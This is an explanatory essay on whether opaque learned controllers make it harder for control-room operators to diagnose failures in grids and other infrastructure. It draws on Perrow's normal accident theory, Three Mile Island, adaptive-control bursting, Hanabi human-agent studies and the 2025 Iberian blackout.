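# Learned Controllers in Critical Infrastructure and Operators' Ability to Diagnose Failures

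## Normal accidents and the task of diagnosis in a control room

Power grids, road traffic, mobile networks and large cooling plants run under automatic control, and people in control rooms supervise the automation and step in when something goes wrong. For most of the history of these systems, engineers wrote the control rules themselves. For example, a relay opens a line when the current stays above a set value, and a control loop moves a valve in proportion to an error. Since the late 2010s, some utilities and companies have begun to use learned controllers, which map measurements to actions using a function, usually a neural network, fitted to data or to a simulation. The fitting produces a control rule that no engineer wrote and that often nobody can read.

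Concern about operators' ability to diagnose failures predates learned controllers. In the 1980s the American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents, which he called normal accidents, happen because several small failures combine in a way that control room operators cannot make sense of in time. Diagnosis is the work of identifying which fault or interaction is producing the observed behaviour. If Perrow was right, anything that slows diagnosis makes catastrophe more likely. It is disputed whether learned controllers slow it more than rule-based automation does, and whether explanations of their decisions could offset the delay.

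### Perrow's theory

Perrow (1999) observes in *Normal accidents* that every part of a system can fail: design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies and environment. Most accidents come from one such failure and its predictable consequences. Perrow (2001), in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, calls these component failure accidents and argues that they are preventable. A system accident, or normal accident, requires two or more failures that interact in a way nobody anticipated when designing the system, writing its procedures or training its operators. Such accidents are rare, and Perrow calls them normal because they are inherent in the structure of the system.

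Two properties of the system matter, and the first is how its parts interact. Linear interactions are the ones people expect, as when a machine on an assembly line stops and the next one runs out of work. Complex interactions follow paths that nobody planned, or that operators have forgotten, often through parts that just happen to be next to each other. Perrow's example is the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis, which grazed a submerged wreck in the Mississippi. The gash happened to be where a cargo tank adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, leaked past a shaft into the engine room, evaporated and exploded. Perrow treats complexity as a matter of degree, and thinks linear interactions predominate even in the most complex systems.

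The other property is coupling. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps come in a fixed order, and the only spare capacity is what designers built in beforehand. A dam is tightly coupled but linear, so when part of it fails, people understand what is happening but cannot stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in for an absent teacher. Perrow is concerned with systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, above all nuclear plants. He also placed power grids on his chart of systems, and in 1981 he described electrical distribution as fairly benign, though able to cause considerable harm.

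Perrow's central claim about operators is that they usually find the interactions "incomprehensible for some critical period of time". This is partly because they see only indirect signs of an interaction, and partly because they do not believe those signs, which fit badly with their existing account of events. So they act on that account. Perrow also described an organisational dilemma in which tight coupling requires fast central decisions, while complexity requires discretion at the lowest level, where someone might notice an odd detail. He saw no clear way to have both without massive redesign.

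### Three Mile Island

Perrow built the theory on the accident of 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Just after 4:00 in the morning, the pumps that fed water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators remove heat from a sealed loop of water that cools the reactor core. Without that cooling, the water in the loop heated up and expanded, and a relief valve opened on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the loop. Eight seconds in, the reactor shut itself down. The valve and the reactor had responded as designed. Pressure then fell, and the valve should have closed at 13 seconds, but it stayed stuck open for two hours and 22 minutes while coolant drained away.

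The utility had added a light for this valve to the control panel after the valve failed a year earlier. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not the valve's actual position. The operators thought the valve was shut.

About two minutes in, the emergency cooling pumps started automatically, pumping about 1,000 gallons a minute into the loop. A few minutes later the operators cut the flow to less than 100 because the water level in the pressurizer was high and rising. They had been trained to fear "going solid", a state in which water fills the whole loop, pressure becomes hard to control and equipment may break. But the level was rising because water in the core was turning to steam and pushing the remaining water up into the pressurizer. No instrument measured the water level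 over the core. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so nobody had seen a need for such an instrument, and staff inferred from a high pressurizer level that the core was under water.

Once the crew believed that the valve was shut and the loop had plenty of water, other readings fell into line.

| Reading | How it fitted the crew's account | What was happening |
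|---|---|---|
| Valve light | The valve has closed | The command had gone out; the valve was stuck open |
| Pressurizer level high and rising | There is too much water in the loop | Steam in the core was displacing water |
| Hot drain pipe below the valve | The valve has leaked for weeks, and the pipe is still cooling | Coolant was pouring through the pipe |
| Sudden pressure spike, later that day | An instrument has malfunctioned | Hydrogen from the damaged core had ignited |

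These readings of the evidence were plausible, since instruments were malfunctioning that morning and the valve had been leaking. In his 1981 article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, Perrow notes that the operators read about 230°F on the drain pipe, while the computer printout, which came about an hour late, showed 285°F. He suspects they misread the display because the higher figure did not fit their explanation of what was happening. More than 100 alarms went off early on, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator later testified that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

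At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and the leak stopped, but by then much of the core had been uncovered. Perrow credits the insight of a new arrival, but the testimony is less clear. One operator said at one point that an incoming supervisor had suggested closing the valve, and at another that the crew could think of nothing else to try.

Eighteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, went through almost the same sequence. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* recounts that for twenty minutes the response there was virtually identical. Then one operator realised what was wrong, and the event ended without serious consequences. The two cases come close to a natural experiment on the value of timely diagnosis, though an imperfect one, because Davis-Besse was running at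 only 9 percent power and had far more margin.

The President's Commission found, however, that if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open. They could have prevented the damage without the right diagnosis, as long as they did not act on the wrong one. Perrow answers that a crew must decide whether to cut the flow before it can know what kind of accident it is in. After Three Mile Island, the manufacturer told plants to keep the pumps running. Within months that instruction proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer moved back towards its earlier one.

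### Critics of the theory

Some criticism came from researchers who studied organisations with very good safety records. La Porte and Consolini (1991), in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, drew on fieldwork in US air traffic control, on Navy aircraft carriers and at the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. These organisations ran hazardous, complex and tightly coupled technology far more reliably than theory predicted. High-reliability researchers, as they came to call themselves, attribute this to training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. Perrow replied by citing the political scientist Scott Sagan, who used both theories to examine accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found the high-reliability account inadequate.

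Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) criticize both theories in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that the high-reliability cases are neither complex nor tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the airspace into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so a controller has time to correct a mistake. This seems right for aircraft but is harder to apply to a power grid, where all the generators in a synchronous area share one frequency and a disturbance spreads within seconds. They also think Perrow is too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, which adds complexity. Engineers can simplify and decouple systems instead. Perrow's later advice included redesigning dangerous systems this way, so he and his critics may disagree less than it seems.

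Others doubt that anyone can test the theory. *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* points out that a run of safe years, however long, does not rule out a future normal accident. Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small category of accidents, has ill-defined concepts and appears to be wrong in some crucial respects. Perrow saw support for it in Frederick Wolf and Eli Berniker's attempt to measure complexity and coupling at petrochemical sites. In 1981 he had also forecast about sixteen more serious nuclear accidents or near accidents in five years, but "near accident" is so loose a term that the forecast is hard to score. The computer date change in 2000 caused many isolated failures, including some in power plants and traffic lights, but they did not combine. Perrow later wrote that the world was less tightly coupled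 than many had thought, which is an important concession for anyone who worries about infrastructure.

The most damaging objection is that Three Mile Island, Perrow's founding case, may not fit his theory. Hopkins (2001) raises this question in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, and the record gives grounds for doubt. After the incident at Davis-Besse, an engineer at the manufacturer warned in writing that operators might cut the emergency cooling too soon. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another utility, described the misleading combination of rising level and falling pressure more than a year before the accident. An NRC official raised the same danger in January 1978, but none of these warnings reached the utilities.

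Perrow answered that people recognise warnings as warnings only afterwards. Utilities sent the NRC some 2,000 event reports a year, and the manufacturer's staff gave the memo low priority among many pressing matters. Some of its experts also disagreed with the memo, because they feared that full cooling would make the system go solid. This explains well why the warnings were not passed on, but it does not show that the accident was unforeseeable, since at least one person had foreseen it in detail. Three Mile Island is therefore weak evidence that some accidents cannot be foreseen, and much better evidence that a competent crew can fail for hours to recognise a fault that someone elsewhere has already described.

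### Controllers, written and learned

A controller is a device or program that reads measurements and acts to keep some quantity where people want it, as a thermostat does with room temperature. In rule-based automation, an engineer writes the rule. An example is u = K × (s − y), where y is a measured voltage, s is the target, K is a gain the engineer chose, and u is the correction. A large plant has thousands of such rules, and their joint behaviour can surprise the people who wrote them. But a person with the documents and enough time can normally find the rule that produced any given action.

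Engineers call the function from observation to action a policy, a = π(o). In a learned controller, π is usually a neural network, and training sets its many numerical weights. In supervised learning, engineers collect observations paired with a good action for each, perhaps from the logs of experienced dispatchers or from a slow optimisation program, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are close to those actions. Reinforcement learning does not require such examples. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula scores each step with a number called the reward. For a grid, the reward might drop whenever a line overloads. Training then adjusts the weights to increase the expected total, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Engineers choose the reward, the simulator and the size of the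 network, but training determines the resulting policy.

Controllers that adjust themselves have surprised operators before. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes "bursting", a fault of the adaptive controllers of the 1970s and 1980s, which estimated the coefficients of a model of the plant while running it. During long calm periods the measurements varied too little to determine the coefficients, so the estimates drifted until the plant began to oscillate. The oscillation supplied the missing information, the estimates recovered, and the plant settled again. An operator who did not know the mechanism would have seen a fault appear and disappear for no apparent reason. Bursting would not arise in the many learned policies whose weights stay fixed in service, but it shows that fitting to data can introduce behaviour that no fixed rule would have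 produced.

An operator's ability to diagnose a failure also depends on whether the system acts directly or advises a person. In closed-loop control, the system's action takes effect without anyone's approval, and the operator learns of it from its consequences. An advisory system proposes an action and a human decides whether to take it. This lets the operator object beforehand and know what was done last, though the advice can still mislead.

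Cooling plants have the clearest record of learned controllers running in a closed loop. Google began with a system that recommended cooling settings for its data centres, and in 2018 announced that it had let the system act directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picked a good one within safety limits. The local rule-based controls checked the action before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, later tested reinforcement learning on the cooling of commercial buildings.

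Elsewhere, as of 2026, learned systems are more often used to give advice than to act autonomously. On transmission grids they mostly forecast and recommend. The GridOptions tool at the Dutch operator TenneT, for example, proposes switching actions to staff. A research group working with China's State Grid went further and installed a reinforcement-learning prototype for voltage control in the Jiangsu control centre, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. For traffic signals, Google's Green Light project suggests new timings to city engineers, while reinforcement learning has been largely limited to simulation and trials. In mobile networks, an industry body called the O-RAN Alliance has specified a platform on which applications from different vendors, including learned ones, can adjust the same radio equipment. Their control loops can be as short as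 ten milliseconds, too fast for an operator to follow each decision.

### From Perrow to learned controllers

Several authors have applied Perrow's theory to AI. Williams and Yampolskiy claim that as AI components take on a larger and more complex role in a system, the system becomes harder to understand, which leads to more normal accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, argue that a normal accident with AI is only a matter of time. They draw on Matthijs Maas (2018) for the point that competitive pressure leads developers to overlook testing, and on Alan Chan (2021) for the point that models can fail when real data differ from their training data. They also add two risk factors to complexity and coupling: the easy availability of AI models and their incompleteness.

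Their essay is mainly about language technology, and they grant that AI models were not yet tightly coupled to one another. But a controller on a power grid takes on the grid's coupling, whatever the model is like inside. The essay also presents Chernobyl as confirming Perrow's theory, though Perrow himself denied that it was a system accident. None of these authors timed operators working with a learned controller, so the case that learned controllers endanger infrastructure still rests on an argument with four premises.

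1. Complex, tightly coupled systems produce unforeseen interactions.
2. Whether these become catastrophes depends on timely diagnosis.
3. Learned controllers make timely diagnosis less likely than rule-based automation does.
4. No available explanation or requirement makes up the loss.

If all four premises hold, replacing written rules with learned policies raises the risk of catastrophe, other things being equal. Let λ be the number of unforeseen interactions a year, p the chance that operators diagnose one in the time they have, and h the chance that an undiagnosed one ends in catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is then roughly λ × (1 − p) × h. The third premise concerns only p, so the conclusion assumes that λ and h stay fixed. A learned controller that kept voltages steadier might lower λ by enough to offset a fall in p, so someone who accepted every premise could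 still favour it on balance. The value of h is also not close to one. Perrow cites a US government count of 17 chemical releases in 20 years with the catastrophic potential of the 1984 Bhopal disaster, none of which met the other conditions that made Bhopal so deadly.

Most of the disagreement is over the third premise, because it is comparative. Everything that baffled the crew at Three Mile Island was rule-based or mechanical, and the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal happened on a grid under conventional automation. If operators already fail to diagnose rule-based systems in time, p is already low and a learned controller can lower it by less. With written rules, though, the answer exists somewhere. Anyone who had looked up the circuit behind the valve light at Three Mile Island could have learned that the light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. No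 document holds the corresponding answer for a neural network, so someone has to compute it, approximate it or do without it.

The fourth premise is so broad that a single method that restored the lost time in a real control room would refute it. Explanations can also do harm. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that a component that only signals a malfunction is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading reason, which they compare to the conflicting pressure gauges at Three Mile Island.

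## What it means for a controller to be opaque

The useful definition of "opaque" in a control room is relative to a person. A controller is opaque to someone who cannot learn, with the means and time available, why it acts as it does. Suppose an operator must act within a time T and would need a time τ to find the reason using the available displays, documents and colleagues. The controller is opaque to that operator when τ is greater than T. Even a relay can be opaque at three in the morning if its settings sheet is locked in an office that opens at nine.

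### Sources and kinds of opacity

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds how a system works. The second is lack of expertise, where the information is available but the reader cannot follow it. The third is the scale and form of the model itself, which even a skilled reader with full access may not understand, because calculations over thousands of numbers do not break down into the kinds of reasons people use. A contract can end secrecy and training can supply expertise, but neither helps much with scale and form. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that the best way to make a system transparent varies from case to case.

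The philosopher Paul Humphreys set a stricter standard in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). He calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of it that bears on whether to trust the result. The process is essentially opaque if human limits make it impossible for the person to know all of those elements. Humphreys had ordinary scientific simulations in mind, so by his standard much of the conventional software in control rooms is probably opaque already. The standard also requires more knowledge than an operator needs, since someone can know why a relay tripped without knowing how its firmware samples the voltage.

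Humphreys' earlier work emphasized the speed of computation, but Creel objects in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is irrelevant. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, but anyone can read the code and the log afterwards. That objection holds for a physicist, who can wait, but not for an operator in the middle of a disturbance. The computer printout at Three Mile Island was such a log, and it came about an hour late.

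Creel's own contribution is to separate three things a person might know about a program:

- the algorithm, meaning the general rule that turns inputs into outputs;
- the code, meaning how the program's parts carry out that rule;
- the run, meaning what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

Understanding a system at one level does not guarantee understanding it at another. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and nobody could find the resulting errors by studying the algorithm or the code. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to compute, but they found coding errors in standard cosmology software only when they compared the results of two packages.

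An engineer may know exactly how a neural network was trained and still not know the rule that training produced. Each decision is easy to trace, at least in principle. A modest policy with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 256 units and 10 outputs has 93,696 connection weights, so someone doing one multiplication a second could work through a single decision in about 26 hours. They would then have the network's action and every intermediate number, but no general account of when the network acts that way.

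### Three things people confuse with opacity

Opacity often comes with unpredictable behaviour, complexity and faults that nobody can diagnose, but each of the four can occur alone.

A system can be unpredictable without being opaque. When two devices on a classic Ethernet cable transmit at once, each waits a random time before trying again. Nobody can predict the wait, but the rule is short and public, and its purpose is obvious.

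A controller can be complex without being opaque. A city might run a thousand traffic signals on fixed timetables, with each junction's timings adjusted to those of its neighbours. The plan is enormous, but an engineer can look up why a given light turned green at 8:14 and knows what it will do tomorrow.

A fault can defeat diagnosis even when the controller is simple and everyone understands it. Imagine a pipe with two valves in series, a single flow meter and a basic control loop. If the flow stops because one valve has jammed shut, the meter reads zero whichever valve it is. What is missing is a measurement, and no explanation of the controller would supply it. (Engineers have a formal property, diagnosability, for whether observations can settle such questions.)

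Suppose a sealed battery charger cuts its output by a third every day at noon because of a timer that the manufacturer has never disclosed. The operators can predict the drop to the minute, the mechanism is simple, and a separate warning light turns on when there is a fault. The charger is still opaque to them because they do not know why its output drops.

Years of regular behaviour can make a learned controller predictable without making it any less opaque, and operators' predictions may fail when conditions change.

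### Five controllers compared

The table compares several controllers using the same questions. The optimiser is a program that schedules generators at the lowest cost within the network's limits. The inverter is the power electronics that connect a solar farm or battery to the grid.

| Controller | Who can state what it will do? | Who can state why? | Who can state what its makers intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
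| Overvoltage relay | Anyone with the settings sheet | A protection engineer | A protection engineer, from the study behind the settings |
| Tuned feedback loop | A control engineer who has the recent measurements | A control engineer, except perhaps for the value of the gain | Anyone who knows the target |
| Optimiser with a stated objective | Often nobody, until it has run | An analyst, from the costs and the limits that apply | Anyone who can read the objective |
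| Vendor's closed inverter control | The vendor; the grid company only from tests or a sealed simulation model | The vendor | The vendor, and the grid company for what the grid rules require |
| Neural policy | Anyone who can run the network, one situation at a time | Nobody, beyond the arithmetic | The engineers who chose the reward or the training examples |

The inverter may be as opaque to the grid company as the neural policy, but somebody at the vendor knows how the inverter works and could be made to explain it. That helps an investigator with months to spare much more than an operator with two minutes.

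The table only partly supports the common claim that a learned controller differs from the others chiefly in having no written specification of its intermediate steps. A technician may have tuned the feedback loop's gain by trial and error twenty years ago and recorded no reason for the value. Old software also accumulates what Creel, following other philosophers, calls kludges: local fixes that make a program work but follow from no principle. The reason for a kludge may be unrecorded even though all of its code is written down.

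The optimiser's intermediate steps are written down, but hardly anyone consults them, because its objective and constraints are enough to explain the schedule. An analyst can say that a cheap generator is running below capacity because the line that serves it is full, and can check that no permitted schedule would cost less, at least for the simpler kinds of scheduling problem. A neural policy trained by reinforcement learning also has a written objective, its reward. But training raised the average reward over many simulated situations, which does not guarantee that today's action is the best one for today's situation, so even engineers who know the reward perfectly cannot derive the action from it.

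The missing steps matter mainly because they leave people with little to check. If a relay set to trip at 110 percent of normal voltage trips at 105, it is faulty, and a technician can prove it. But when a unit in the middle of a neural network outputs 0.37, no document gives the value it should have had. Engineers can rule out corruption by confirming that the weights match the stored copy, but this doesn't show whether the policy they trained responds correctly to the current situation.

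### Bursting: a written rule that puzzled its designers

Bursting, the intermittent oscillation of adaptive controllers, is the strongest evidence that a controller can be opaque even with a written specification. Engineers had written down every step of the estimation rule, and the oscillations still surprised them.

Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, reduces the problem to a very small example. The plant obeys

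y(t+1) = θ₀ y(t) + a + u(t)

where y is the output, u is the controller's action, θ₀ is a coefficient the controller has to estimate, and a is a constant disturbance that the designer left out of the model. The controller sets u(t) = y₀ − θ̂(t) y(t), where y₀ is the target and θ̂ is its current estimate of θ₀. If the estimate were right and a were zero, the output would reach the target in one step. Writing e for the estimation error θ̂ − θ₀, the whole system becomes

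y(t+1) = y₀ + a − e(t) y(t)

e(t+1) = e(t) + γ y(t) [a − e(t) y(t)] / [α + y(t)²]

where γ and α are tuning constants. While the output sits at the target, a wrong coefficient and a missing constant have the same effect, and the measurements cannot separate them. The estimate therefore drifts towards the value at which its error cancels the disturbance, e = a/y₀. The output is then exactly right and the model is wrong.

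Each small deviation in the output returns at the next step multiplied by roughly −e. As e approaches 1, the output swings from one side of the target to the other, and the swings barely die away. With Åström's values of y₀ = 1 and α = γ = 0.1, the quiet state is stable for a positive disturbance only while a stays below about 0.95. Above that, the swings grow into a burst. These large swings provide the missing information, so the correction pulls the estimate back towards θ₀, the output settles, and the drift begins again.

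Anderson (1985), in *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena*, connected bursts with this shortage of information. "Persistency of excitation" means that signals keep varying enough to determine the coefficients. Åström shows that noise can also cause bursts when it enters the coefficients through the adaptation. In his simplest noisy model, the average output decays to zero, but the variance grows without limit once the noise in the coefficient is strong enough. An operator who watched only the output would have trouble telling a drifting estimate from a noisy one.

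Twenty years after the 1985 paper, *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) concluded that practitioners had been right to distrust adaptive control, because several of its methods had defects that were not immediately apparent. A controller can therefore be completely specified and still be opaque, even to experts with years to study it.

But the specification also let engineers explain bursting. The stability limit above follows from the two equations by a few lines of algebra, and it shows an engineer what to change. Åström produces bursting in simulation just by including the constant that the designer's model lacks. Williams and Yampolskiy therefore seem to go too far when they argue that designers had no way of predicting it because it appears only when the controller runs a real plant. An operator with a display of θ̂ could also have seen the estimate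 drifting while the output still looked normal. A neural policy usually has no internal number with such a clear meaning, and no one has a short derivation that explains its behaviour in general. Bursting therefore weakens the contrast between written and learned controllers but does not remove it.

### People working with written and learned partners

Few studies directly compare how well people understand learned and rule-based systems. In an early one, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues paired 29 adults with two computer partners in a card game. Hanabi players cooperate to stack cards in order, up to a score of 25. Each player sees the partner's cards but not their own, and hints are limited, so players have to work out why their partner did something. One partner, SmartBot, followed written rules, while the other,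 Other-Play, had learned by reinforcement learning, using a method meant to help it play with unfamiliar partners. Each person played three games with each partner, in varying order, without being told which was which.

The researchers expected people to score better with the learned partner, Other-Play, and to prefer it. Scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.709). When comparing the two partners directly afterwards, participants favoured SmartBot on every question except mental workload, where they were split. They trusted it more, found it more reliable and said they understood it better. The 19 self-rated experts judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed. One of them had scored 70 points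 in total with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot.

Part of the reason may be that the agents use private conventions. Some Other-Play agents, for example, use a colour hint to signal that they will discard their fifth card, a convention that a human partner could learn only by long observation. One participant complained, "I gave him information and he just throws it away". Some people reported a low workload because they had given up on coordinating with the agent, so a low reported workload in a control room does not necessarily mean that the system is well designed.

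The experiment compared one learned agent with one written agent, so it cannot show that learning itself was the cause. Other-Play's particular way of playing and the small sample of mostly expert players may each account for much of the result. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) used a larger Hanabi experiment, with 241 people, to look for measurable properties that make people see an agent as a better or worse partner. The researchers first scored the agents without human players, using measures from task performance, information theory and game theory, and then correlated those scores with the participants' preferences.

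Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, had 94 students play Hanabi with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. They predicted that the learned agent would get the lowest ratings for cooperation because its style of play is harder to interpret, and they report that their rating scales distinguished better partners from worse ones. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner tend to play badly with anyone else, so a low rating could reflect bad play as easily as opacity. Ratings also measure understanding only indirectly, and neither this experiment nor the one from 2021 asked players to find a fault in their partner under time pressure.

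## Rule-based automation that operators could not read in time

Operators working under time pressure have often failed to diagnose faults in rule-based automation written by engineers. That record is the baseline for judging whether learned controllers make diagnosis harder.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. More than 50 million people had no power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, convened a panel of 49 experts, led by two from unaffected grid companies in Austria and Hungary. The panel published its final report in March 2026. According to the accompanying summary, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), this was the most severe European blackout in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage,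 though the panel found no single root cause.

Its account depends on the idea of reactive power. In an alternating-current grid, some energy does no work for customers and just flows back and forth between the generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Reactive power measures the size of this exchange. By convention, capacitors produce it and coils absorb it. Producing it pushes the local voltage up, and absorbing it pulls the voltage down. The power engineer Bialek, in *Iberian blackout*, explains that a transmission line does both. The line's capacitance produces an amount that hardly changes, while its inductance absorbs an amount that grows with the square of the current. Its net output is roughly

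Q = B V² − X I²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are fixed properties of the line. A heavily loaded line therefore lowers the voltage and a lightly loaded one raises it.

On the morning of the blackout, wind and solar made up about 70 percent of Spanish generation, most of it in the south-west. Voltage has to be controlled locally, but Bialek counts only ten conventional plants, fewer than usual, that were continuously adjusting their reactive power to the voltage, and most of them were in the centre and north. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the evening before. According to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), another unit replaced it overnight. After security assessments in the morning, the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, concluded that it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

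At 12:03, power and voltage on the peninsula began to swing at 0.63 Hz, about once every second and a half, and continued for about five minutes. The panel traced this to a power converter, a class of device that includes inverters. Bialek attributes it to malfunctioning controls at a solar plant he does not name. At 12:19 a slower swing began, at about 0.2 Hz, and lasted three minutes. It followed a well-known pattern in which generators in Iberia swing in opposition to those in eastern Europe.

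The Spanish and French operators followed a common protocol. They switched in extra transmission lines, reduced the flow from Spain to France, and set the high-voltage direct-current (HVDC) link between the two countries to carry a fixed amount of power. Extra lines lower the impedance between the two regions, which makes the connection stiffer, and a smaller flow puts less strain on it. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (Venkatasubramanian, Menuka and colleagues, 2026) reports that damping, a measure of how fast a swing dies away, then rose from near zero to about 6 percent for the 0.63 Hz swing and about 4 percent for the 0.2 Hz swing. It also reports that going from two parallel lines to six in a standard four-generator test grid raised damping from 4.4 to 7.0 percent.

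The same measures also raised the voltage. If an operator connects an identical line in parallel with one carrying a current I, each line carries half the current, so together they absorb 2 × X(I/2)² = XI²/2, half of what the single line absorbed. The capacitance doubles, so the net output goes from BV² − XI² to 2BV² − XI²/2. Red Eléctrica did this with ten lines according to Bialek, or eleven according to Venkatasubramanian and colleagues. Cutting exports reduced the currents further. The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations. Someone had to decide to reconnect each reactor and then do it by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service.

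At that point the swings had stopped and voltages were below 420 kilovolts (kV), well within the 435 kV that Spanish rules allowed on the 400 kV grid. Over the next 48 seconds, large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts (MW). These plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the power they generated, whatever the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this proportion is about 0.2 at a power factor of 0.98. The cut therefore removed about 100 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) of absorption while the voltage was already rising. Spain had for many years required renewable plants to be capable of controlling voltage but had not used the capability, according to the American research institute EPRI (2025). The grid operator planned to start using it in the last quarter of 2025.

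At 12:32:57 an overvoltage relay near Granada disconnected a transformer. The plants connected through it had been supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr of reactive power, and without that absorption the voltage rose further. Nineteen seconds later, relays disconnected 727 MW of generation near Badajoz, and in the next two seconds another 928 MW across five provinces. Each time, the grid lost more plants that had been absorbing reactive power, which brought neighbouring plants closer to the voltage at which their own relays would act.

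At 12:33:19 the peninsula began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers when the frequency falls, worked as designed. But customers' equipment also absorbs reactive power, so, as Bialek explains, disconnecting it raised the voltage again. The alternating-current lines to France tripped at 12:33:21. The HVDC link kept exporting at its fixed setting until it failed three seconds later.

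Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds. Only equipment that adjusts itself, such as generators with voltage control, HVDC converters and electronic compensators, could have limited the voltage rise in that time. Even an operator who understood everything at 12:32:50 could not have acted manually in time to help.

Operators' understanding could have helped earlier, in the nearly half an hour between the start of the 0.63 Hz swing and the final rise in voltage. During that time, the measures used to damp the oscillations were using up the voltage margin. Bialek calls the direct cause an overlooked interaction between oscillations and voltage stability, which sounds very much like the unexpected interactions Perrow describes. But Bialek also says that the rise in voltage was not unexpected, and any power engineer knows that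 lightly loaded lines raise voltage. The operators seem to have known the mechanism but not how little margin they had left.

### Settings, measurements and closed inverters

Relay settings were part of the reason. Most of Europe limits the 400 kV grid to 420 kV. Spain allowed 435 kV at times, while its rules required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. This left a margin of at most 5 kV. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports the panel's finding that some plants had set their overvoltage relays below the required limits, and that some relays acted at once instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. People had chosen and entered each of these settings, but an operator who relied on the rules would have misjudged when those plants would disconnect.

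The relays also did not necessarily measure the voltage that the control room was watching. Albustami and Taha explain that many relays measure voltage inside the plant or on the plant's side of a transformer. When the Granada transformer tripped, the transmission grid beside it was at 417.9 kV, which was acceptable even under the stricter European limit.

According to pv magazine, operators also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system needed and what the generators supplied. Several large conventional plants met their reference value less than 75 percent of the time. Distribution companies had no production data for generators below 1 MW, which are mostly rooftop solar panels. In the last minute before the Granada trip, about 208 MW of small wind and solar plants cut their output or disconnected for reasons nobody has established. Net demand on the distribution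 grids also rose by about 317 MW, partly because rooftop panels were switching off automatically.

By contrast, the control room could see the oscillations well. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) describes algorithms that detected even a harmless oscillation at 10:30 from high-speed measurements. Operators therefore saw the oscillations they stopped much more clearly than the problem they were creating in the process.

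Europe's scale for classifying grid incidents was also a poor guide to the danger. A reprinted chapter of the final report, *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), shows that none of the oscillations met any of the scale's criteria. Voltage in Spain exceeded 110 percent of nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a violation only after 30 seconds.

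The converter behind the 0.63 Hz swing poses a different problem. Software with many control loops determines how an inverter responds to the grid, and the grid company usually has only a model of that software that its engineers can run but not inspect. They can test the situations they think of, but they may not think of the one in which two manufacturers' products begin to disturb each other.

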